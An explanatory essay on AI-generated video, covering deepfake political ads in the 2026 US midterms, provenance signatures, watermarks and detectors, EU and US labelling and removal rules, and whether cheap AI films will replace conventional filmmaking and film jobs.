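Campaigns used this technology on a large scale in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (November 2026), citing the journalism institute Poynter, reports that the $187 million was over 3,000 times the spending in 2024, which was therefore no more than about $62,000. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party placed about 90 per cent of the advertisements.

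Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (October 2026) describes uses ranging from substitutes for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a candidate for the Senate in Texas. Deepfakes may not account for most of the spending. An invented street scene may not mislead anyone about a fact, but a fabricated speech attributes words to a real person who never said them, as the Clooney and Obama videos did.

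By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. At least 155 of them, more than 70 per cent, did not disclose the use of AI. The figures do not measure how many voters believed the videos or changed their votes because of them. Campaigns released the videos under sponsors' names, so voters knew they came from someone with an interest in persuading them. Clooney was more worried about clips that look like news.

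### Signed records of origin and watermarks

One proposed remedy is to prove which recordings are genuine. A camera or editing program that follows the C2PA standard, which many technology companies and news organisations support, attaches a signed record to a file. The software computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file's contents, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later changes even one pixel, the file's new hash won't match the signed one.

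The signature shows who vouched for the file and whether it has changed since, but not whether the scene was genuine. A camera can also sign a picture it did not take. In 2025 Nikon cancelled the signing certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer found a way to make it do this.

Distribution is a bigger problem, because many websites remove the record when a user uploads a video. *The Washington Post* tested this in *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) with an AI video that carried one. Only YouTube gave users any sign that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description. Most genuine videos have no record either, so a missing record is poor evidence of a fake.

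Watermarks identify what AI has made. A visible watermark is a logo on the picture, which people can crop out, blur or paint over. Within days of OpenAI releasing its Sora 2 video app in 2025, websites were offering to remove its logo. Clooney correctly told ynet that watermarks could be removed. He also said that the aspect ratio, the proportions of the picture, was one of the few remaining ways to recognise AI video, but this is a poor test because anyone can change the proportions by cropping.

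An invisible watermark hides a faint pattern across the whole picture. In a simple version, the program follows a secret random pattern to make half the pixels one step brighter and the other half one step darker. To find the watermark, a detector subtracts the picture's average brightness, counts each pixel as positive or negative according to the same pattern, and takes the average. In an unmarked picture the ups and downs almost cancel out. If the brightness typically varies by 50 steps and the picture has a million pixels, the result will usually be within about

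50 / √1,000,000 = 0.05

of zero, while a marked picture gives a result close to 1. The difference is too faint for a viewer to notice but very clear to the detector. Newer systems use AI to place and read the pattern, so that it is more likely to survive compression and cropping.

A determined person can still remove a watermark. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under fairly general conditions, no watermark can resist every attack that leaves the quality intact. Without knowing the secret pattern, an attacker can make many small random changes, keeping those that do not spoil the picture, until the pattern is gone. It is even easier to download a publicly available model and switch off the part that adds the watermark. Watermarks therefore mainly help to identify fakes by people who did not try to hide them.

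### Detection software

Detection programs look for traces that AI leaves in a picture, such as odd textures or lip movements that do not match the sound. They tend to do worse on kinds of fake they were not trained on. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated on social media in 2024, including 45 hours of video. On a standard measure of how well a program ranks fakes above real clips, the best freely available video detectors scored about 50 per cent lower than they had on older test collections. Commercial programs did better but fell short of the researchers' estimate of how well human forensic experts do.

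Even an accurate detector wrongly flags many real videos if fakes are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 videos are fake, a detector that correctly classifies 95 per cent of both fake and real videos will catch 95 fakes but also flag 4,995 real videos, so fewer than 2 per cent of its warnings will be correct. A politician caught on one of those real videos could then cite the result to support a false denial. Platforms that show every result to the public run this risk. Newsrooms avoid most of it if they use a detector to choose which clips to examine more closely.

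### Labelling rules and removal

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required a business or other organisation that makes a deepfake with AI to say that the content is artificial. A clearly artistic, satirical or fictional work needs only a notice that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment. An AI Monroe in *Flesh Impact* would therefore have needed at most a brief notice at European screenings.

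The Act also requires companies that supply AI generators to mark the output in a form that other software can detect. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to give systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. For a large company, the maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The disclosure duty does not cover people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so it may not apply to a fan who makes a joke video of Clooney and Obama. Fraudsters and foreign intelligence services will ignore it. If viewers come to expect labels on AI videos, they may also trust an unlabelled fake more. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people became more likely to believe false headlines without them.

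A deepfake can influence even viewers who accept a label identifying it as fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), the psychologists Clark and Lewandowsky showed several hundred people a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and specifically warned some of them that it was a deepfake. The warning reduced the video's influence, but many who believed the warning still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt.

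Removal avoids that problem only if it happens before many people have watched. In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a complaint from the victim. It does not cover an invented political conversation. The NO FAKES bill would cover more, but the First Amendment strongly protects political speech. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that required large platforms to block deceptive election deepfakes, because it conflicted with a federal law that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts.

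People who benefit from the liar's dividend could also abuse a fast removal system. A politician could report an embarrassing but genuine video as a deepfake, and a platform that faced a penalty for leaving a fake online would have good reason to remove the video before investigating.

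## The forecast of cheap AI films and lost jobs

Clooney was more worried about news than about film, but at the Venice symposium he also predicted that AI would put many film workers out of a job, including actors, crew members and visual effects supervisors. According to Screen Daily, he expected people to be able to use a phone to make the kind of film that now costs a studio a couple of hundred million dollars. Gyllenhaal had a similar expectation and asked who would still pay for a film made the old way.

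Several features made entirely with AI reached cinemas in autumn 2026. They were cheap to make, as Gyllenhaal had expected, but there is little sign yet that they make money.

### The speakers in Venice

The talent agency CAA was one of the two organisers of the symposium, which took place in the Scuola Vecchia della Misericordia. Talent agencies earn a commission on their clients' pay, so CAA had a direct interest in how AI affects actors' fees.

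Alberto Barbera, the festival's artistic director, opened the event. That year he had programmed *Be Brave*, an entirely AI-made documentary about Renzo Rosso, the founder of the jeans brand Diesel. The Oman Observer quotes him calling it "a very interesting experience".

Most of the speakers worked in the arts, including the directors Lee Daniels and Shannon Murphy, the composer Alexandre Desplat, the producer Lorenzo Mieli and the artists Marc Quinn and Kennedy Yanko. Darren Walker runs the production company Anonymous Content, Meredith Whittaker is president of the messaging service Signal, and Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça heads the Vatican's department for culture and education. None of the twelve speakers named by Screen Daily and Maitlis works for a company that makes video generators.

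Speakers expected AI to destroy jobs on a large scale, from art departments to visual effects. Many also saw benefits, such as advances in medical research, and some thought AI would help young film-makers who lack money and equipment. Quinn doubted that AI could replace creativity, which he called communication between human beings. Maitlis asked the cardinal whether he would call the power of companies like Google and Facebook "evil", but she could not follow his answer because Clooney had picked up her translation headphones by mistake.

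### Gyllenhaal's argument

The A.V. Club has the fullest account of Gyllenhaal's remarks on budgets. Somebody had told her that a film costing $40 million would soon cost $4 million with AI, and perhaps eventually $40,000. She did not name the person or explain how they reached these figures. She accepted that such prices would give more people a chance to make films. But if a film made for $4 million is commercially good enough, she said, nobody will give a director $10 million to do it the old way. She allowed that there might still be "a tiny, tiny little market" for films made that way.

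For comparison, Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial*, the OpenAI drama that Amazon dropped, cost $40 million, according to Bogen's *We saw ‘Artificial’ before everyone else* (2026).

Her conclusion holds only if AI reduces the total cost of a film and not just the cost of its images, audiences accept the result, and financiers care only about profit. To see how much depends on the audience, suppose the producer receives $5 from every ticket after the cinema takes its share.

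| Cost of each film | Films for $40 million | Tickets each film must sell to recover its cost |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 1 | 8,000,000 |
| $4 million | 10 | 800,000 |
| $40,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |

A thousand films that each sell 8,000 tickets need 8 million customers in total, as many as the single expensive film. Unless people start watching far more films, a studio gains little by making a thousand of them. It would save $36 million by making one film for $4 million instead of $40 million, and much of that money would have gone on wages.

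Cheap films let a financier spread the risk. If each film has an independent one in ten chance of becoming a hit, ten films have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent chance of producing at least one. This only helps if an AI film is about as likely to succeed as an ordinary one.

The $10 million film costs $6 million more than its AI rival, so at $5 a ticket it has to sell 1.2 million more tickets to earn the same profit. A financier who thinks a good director and real actors can attract that many more people should still fund it. Gyllenhaal was assuming they can't attract that many when she said nobody would fund the more expensive film.

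### Costs that AI does not cut

Production budgets usually leave out marketing, and an AI film needs as much of it as any other. If marketing costs $15 million in either case, the $10 million film costs $25 million in total and the $4 million film costs $19 million, so the saving falls from 60 per cent to 24 per cent.

Fees are another obstacle, because any cost that AI doesn't reduce sets a minimum price for the film. In an invented example, $12 million of a $40 million budget goes to the writer, director and stars, and AI does the remaining $28 million of work for a tenth of the price. The film then costs $12 million + $2.8 million = $14.8 million. To get down to $4 million, the producer would also have to cut the fees to $1.2 million, probably by doing without stars.

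Conventional filmmaking can also be cheap. A few days after the symposium, Clooney told The Ankler about *Furies*, a film set in Beirut that he was executive producing. It had just premiered at Venice, and the crew had shot it for less than $1 million.

Not all financiers look for the highest return, either. Clooney gave that interview at a summit in France that also launched a $1 billion initiative to support independent film. Genesis paid for *Flesh Impact* to improve its reputation and did not need to sell tickets. Public funds, patrons and sponsors might therefore sustain a larger market than Gyllenhaal's "tiny" one, though most directors would not enjoy depending on them.

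### Whether cheap tools help newcomers

Two days before the symposium, Gyllenhaal told journalists that the shortage of women directors was a systemic problem and that women found it harder to get financing, as Chitwood (2026) reports in *Maggie Gyllenhaal Says Lack of Female Directors Is Systemic Problem*. Directors who can't raise $10 million today would lose little if budgets of that size disappeared.

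There is some evidence from South Korea that film-makers want to make films with AI. In 2026 the Korean Film Council set up a fund of 2.2 billion won (about $1.65 million) for such films, according to *AI와 영화 실험은 끝났나?* (2026), the introduction to a special issue of the Korean film magazine Cine21. The council received 134 applications for about eight grants to make features, according to Cho Hyun-na's industry survey in the same issue, *AI는 영화를 어떻게 바꾸었나* (2026). Most applicants will not have received a grant, and those who finish a film without one still need a distributor and an audience.

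People can also use AI to make films that no budget would have allowed. *Dreams of Violets*, by the Iranian-born artist Ash Koosha, uses testimony and real footage to reconstruct the violent suppression of protests in Iran in January 2026. In *기술이 허문 장벽, 관객이 세운 경계*, a survey of foreign AI films, Lee Ja-yeon (2026) argues that the film matters less for saving money than for giving a voice to someone who could not film at the scene. But some viewers criticised the characters' weak facial expressions and worried that AI might turn a real tragedy into grotesque images.

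### Actors who lend only their faces

The proposal that Gyllenhaal ask actors who trust her for their likenesses makes sense as a way to save money. An actor who lends only a face does not have to spend weeks on set, and the production gets a face the public knows without needing a camera crew, lights or costumes for the scenes.

For Gyllenhaal, that would remove the part of the work she values most. Screen Daily quotes her as saying she "finds the life inside the work" by interacting with her actors, cinematographer, production designer and gaffer (the head of the lighting crew). Actors who had only licensed their likenesses would not be there to surprise her. Her objection is more about how she makes a film than how it looks, so better software would not resolve it.

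In an interview by Kim Cheol-hong (2026), *끝없이 다시 만들 수 있는 세계에서*, Moon Shin-woo, one of the directors of the Korean AI feature *Raphael*, predicts that some actors will provide only their image rights and not act at all. CAA already offers to scan its clients' faces, bodies and voices and store the results for them in its CAA Vault. Where union terms apply, the actor would negotiate a fee for the use of their likeness.

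### Whether AI can make a star

Clooney accepted that AI would replace some actors, but he told the symposium that it would have the same problem as every director, "which is how you make a star", TechRadar reported. He had said in late 2025 that nobody can really describe what makes someone a star, and that it isn't looks (Geo News, *George Clooney admits Hollywood is 'rattled'*). If he is right, a producer cannot simply ask a video generator for a star.

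In September 2025 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA condemned Tilly Norwood, the first widely publicised computer-generated character whose makers promoted her as an actress. Fox News' *Actor George Clooney claims the rise of AI technology is dangerous* quotes the union as saying that audiences were not interested in computer-generated content "untethered from the human experience". The union exists to protect actors' jobs, so it is not a neutral judge of what audiences want.

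At the Busan festival in October 2026, the Chinese actress Fan Bingbing said that she sometimes watches the short AI dramas popular in China and finds the faces hard to remember because the characters look alike (Park Jeong-min, 2026, *3년 만에 부산영화제 찾은 판빙빙*). Yeon Sang-ho, the director of *Train to Busan*, offers a possible reason. He told Baek (2026, *AI movies make leap from short clips to big screen*) that AI is "the sum of common patterns" and therefore cannot capture what is unique about a person. This is too strong as a technical claim, since a film-maker can adapt a model to one unusual face, but it is more plausible as a description of what a general model tends to produce without such adaptation.

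Clooney has weakened his argument elsewhere. The entertainment site Bolavip quotes him telling *Variety* that people no longer go to see a film because of the name above the title. If stars no longer sell films, a producer loses less by doing without them.

### *Steelay* and *Raphael*

*Steelay*, a robot action film directed by the Korean actress Seol Woo-in, opened in Korean cinemas on 21 October 2026. *15초를 90분으로* (Park Jong-jin, 2026) reports that its makers built the 90-minute film from 15-second generated clips. *'Steelay' opens new era for AI feature films* (Baek, 2026) puts the budget at less than about 1 billion won ($750,000) and the production time at six months. The company hired human actors for the voices because generated speech can sound unnatural.

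The budget is less than a fifth of the $4 million that Gyllenhaal mentioned, but about nineteen times $40,000. The team rejected roughly 13,000 alternatives. Since 90 minutes would require at least 360 clips of 15 seconds, it may have discarded up to 36 for every one it kept.

Baek is a little inconsistent in the review, mentioning visibly artificial images and awkward movement but concluding that the film looks and sounds as good as standard commercial ones. Seol had started directing with AI only the year before, when she released five shorts, so she is a good example of the newcomers the speakers in Venice had in mind.

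*Raphael*, a 138-minute science fiction film that opened on 25 November, is longer and more ambitious. An ageing dictator sends an android that looks like his younger self to wipe out rebels, and the android begins to have feelings. Its three directors planned and wrote the film themselves, then used AI for everything else, including the voices, music and sound effects (Baek, 2026, *AI movie 'Raphael' impresses visually, lacks fresh plot*).

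The work took 14 months, partly because the tools kept changing. Yang Ik-june, one of the directors, told Kim that the team at first generated the pictures, then made the sound separately and matched the lips to it. During production a new tool came out that could generate both together, but its scenes did not match the tone of the ones already finished. The team often replaced whole shots and had to set a clear standard for when to stop. Moon said they had given up many of their plans for the story and direction because the early tools could not show even simple emotions.

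Neither Baek's review nor Kim's interview gives a budget. Cine21's entry for *Raphael* lists 641 admissions but gives no date, so the figure is a poor guide to how the film did.

Critics disagreed about the film. Baek found the images polished, with none of the sudden changes in a character's appearance that are common in AI videos, but thought the plot too familiar. Kim (2026) was much harsher in *불완전함은 어떻게 미학이 될 수 있을까*, writing that people and objects look plausible until they move, and that the acting is too far below a human actor's to compare. He made an exception for moments when the android meets human emotion and hesitates in a slightly wrong way, because this suits a machine. One critic on Cine21's panel gave the film one point out of ten, and another gave it four.

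Kim wondered whether he had judged *Raphael* more severely because he knew that AI had made it, and concluded that he would never find out. Gyllenhaal also knew which version she was watching when she rejected the AI Monroe. Still, both found the acting weak. The directors of *Raphael* partly agree. Yang said that actors and cameras give a film an energy of their own, and that he wanted AI film to become a separate genre, like animation, instead of replacing ordinary films.

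### A Chinese flop and Jia Zhangke's short

The clearest box office evidence comes from *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, an AI science fiction feature that opened in China in October 2026. Lee reports that nearly 100 people worked on it over about two years and that it cost more than 10 million yuan (roughly $1.4 million). Ticket sales in its first three weeks were about 1.8 million yuan, less than a fifth of its cost, before cinemas took their share. Viewers complained about the rambling story, stiff movement and unnatural dialogue.

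The number of workers is surprisingly high for a film that is supposed to show how AI saves labour. If 100 people had worked on it full-time for two years, 10 million yuan would pay each of them only 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) a year, with nothing left for computing. Most of them presumably worked on it for less time or for very little money.

Chinese audiences do not reject AI video in general. Lee writes that AI short dramas drew more than 200 billion views on the video platform Douyin in September 2026. She suggests that people tolerate AI in casual viewing but look for human creativity when they choose a film at the cinema. This would support Walker, who told the symposium that young people were pushing back against technology and returning to cinemas and live events. But one flop is not enough to show that Lee's explanation is right, because *Sanxingdui* may simply have been a bad film,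 and watching a short drama on a phone costs almost nothing.

Some people object to AI films before seeing them. In February 2026 the American cinema chain AMC dropped plans to show *Thanksgiving Day*, an AI animated short that had won a festival prize, after people on social media criticized the plans and some called for a boycott.

Jia Zhangke, one of China's best-known directors, used AI in a short that recreates a collapsing building from his film *Still Life* (2006) and a bicycle scene from *Platform* (2000), with an AI-generated Jia looking on. In another scene, two generated Jias sit side by side and talk (Lee Gyu-hee, 2026, *AI와 영화 창작자… 어떤 가능성을 열어갈 것인가*). Unlike Monroe, Jia agreed to be replicated, and he also directed the short.

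Jia told a seminar in Busan that he had made three AI shorts in two years to understand what the technology could do. He thought making one or two such films was more useful than having "emotional debates". Baek's report of the seminar doesn't give the shorts' budgets, schedules or audiences. They would be a poor test of a forecast about commercial films anyway, because Jia made them to learn. They do show that a director with a reputation and access to real actors can find something in AI he wants to keep.

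Short AI films can be quick to make. Yeon made a four-part AI series, *Paradise Lost Universe*, in two weeks and thought its characters acted "quite well", although he did not expect AI to replace real actors easily. Elon Musk's seven-minute AI version of the *Odyssey* took three main creators less than two weeks. Like Yeon's series, it did not have to sell tickets. It soon had 7.3 million views on X, which Musk owns, but Peter Bradshaw, the *Guardian*'s critic, gave it one star.

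The best-received AI film in Lee's survey is *Post Truth*, a documentary by the Turkish director Alkan Avcıoğlu about how technology changes people's sense of what is true. He edited it from more than 60 hours of generated footage. It won an audience award at a documentary festival and found distributors in Australia, New Zealand and Scandinavia. Artificial pictures suit that subject, much as an android's stiffness suits the best moments of *Raphael*, but they would not suit most of the $10 million dramas that Gyllenhaal wants to protect.

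### What has happened to film jobs

Film workers have already lost many jobs, but mostly for reasons other than AI. In Los Angeles County, employment in the motion picture industry fell from about 142,000 at the end of 2022 to about 100,000 two years later, a drop of 30 per cent. OpenAI did not release its video model Sora to the public until December 2024, the last month of that period.

If AI were the main cause of the lost jobs, the main change would be fewer people on each production, not fewer productions. FilmLA, the area's film permit office, counted 36,792 days of location shooting in 2022 and 23,480 in 2024, a fall of 36 per cent. Filming fell at least as fast as employment, so the decline in production is large enough to explain the lost jobs without AI. Writers and actors went on strike in 2023, streaming companies cut their spending, and many productions moved to places with better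 tax incentives. FilmLA's count fell by another 16 per cent in 2025, to 19,694 days.

This comparison is rough, because the permits do not cover work inside studios. It is also of little use for judging visual effects work, which companies often send to Britain, Canada or India. But the largest recent collapse in that business, Technicolor Group's, also had other causes. Technicolor, which owned the effects company MPC, shut down most of its operations in early 2025. Its management blamed the slow recovery from the pandemic, the cost of separating from its former parent company, and the drop in orders after the writers' strike.

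Asked about a merger at his Venice press conference, Clooney said he always worries when big companies consolidate, because many people usually lose their jobs (Atlas News).

The best-known estimate of AI's own effect comes from CVL Economics, a consultancy that surveyed 300 leaders of American entertainment companies in late 2023. Three-quarters said AI had already helped their division to eliminate, reduce or combine jobs. CVL estimated that AI would affect about 204,000 entertainment jobs within three years, though an affected job may change without disappearing. The Animation Guild and other groups representing the workers at risk commissioned the study. The survey is better evidence of what employers intended than of how many people they dismissed.

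Clooney told The Ankler that he was most concerned about "below-the-line" jobs. The term covers most of the crew, whose wages appear in a film's budget below those of the writers, director and stars. He also expected composers to suffer. A producer of low-budget television could ask AI for a score in the style of Desplat that was just different enough to avoid a lawsuit, and the result would be good enough. Such losses may be hard to find in employment figures, since many composers are freelancers and would get fewer commissions.

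AI is already changing which workers Korean companies need. Cho reports that CJ ENM, a large entertainment company, made a film in 2026 by shooting real actors in an indoor studio and generating the backgrounds with AI. The film still used actors but presumably required less work from location crews and set builders. The effects company Westworld, on the other hand, recently hired specialists in painted backgrounds and compositing (combining separate images into one shot) for its AI department. It used AI to put a lion into a television drama when no Korean company could create one conventionally in time.

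Even film-makers who specialise in AI want to keep some of these workers. On a panel at an industry conference in October 2026, the director Eliza McNitt said AI tools helped her communicate more clearly with her crew (Loving, 2026, *AI Filmmakers Say Humans Need to Be Involved in Productions*). The panellists sell or use AI, so they had reason to be reassuring.

### How film awards treat AI

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, does not ban films that use AI. Under its April 2025 rules, using such tools neither helped nor harmed a film's chances of a nomination, but voters were to consider how central a human was to the creative work.

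In 2026 the Academy restricted its acting awards to roles that a person demonstrably performed, with their consent, and required screenplays to have a human author. The android in *Raphael* could not be nominated for acting, although the rules do not exclude the film from every other category. If AI replaced an actress's face with someone else's, her eligibility would be harder to decide, because she did perform the role.

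Some festivals do accept AI films. In July 2026 the Bucheon International Fantastic Film Festival in South Korea opened its AI competition to features as well as shorts. The Turkish film critics' association nominated *Post Truth* for its editing and music.

Awards matter to Gyllenhaal's forecast because films with modest budgets and serious roles often depend on awards for publicity. As long as only people can win acting prizes, a financier who wants one has a commercial reason to hire real actors.
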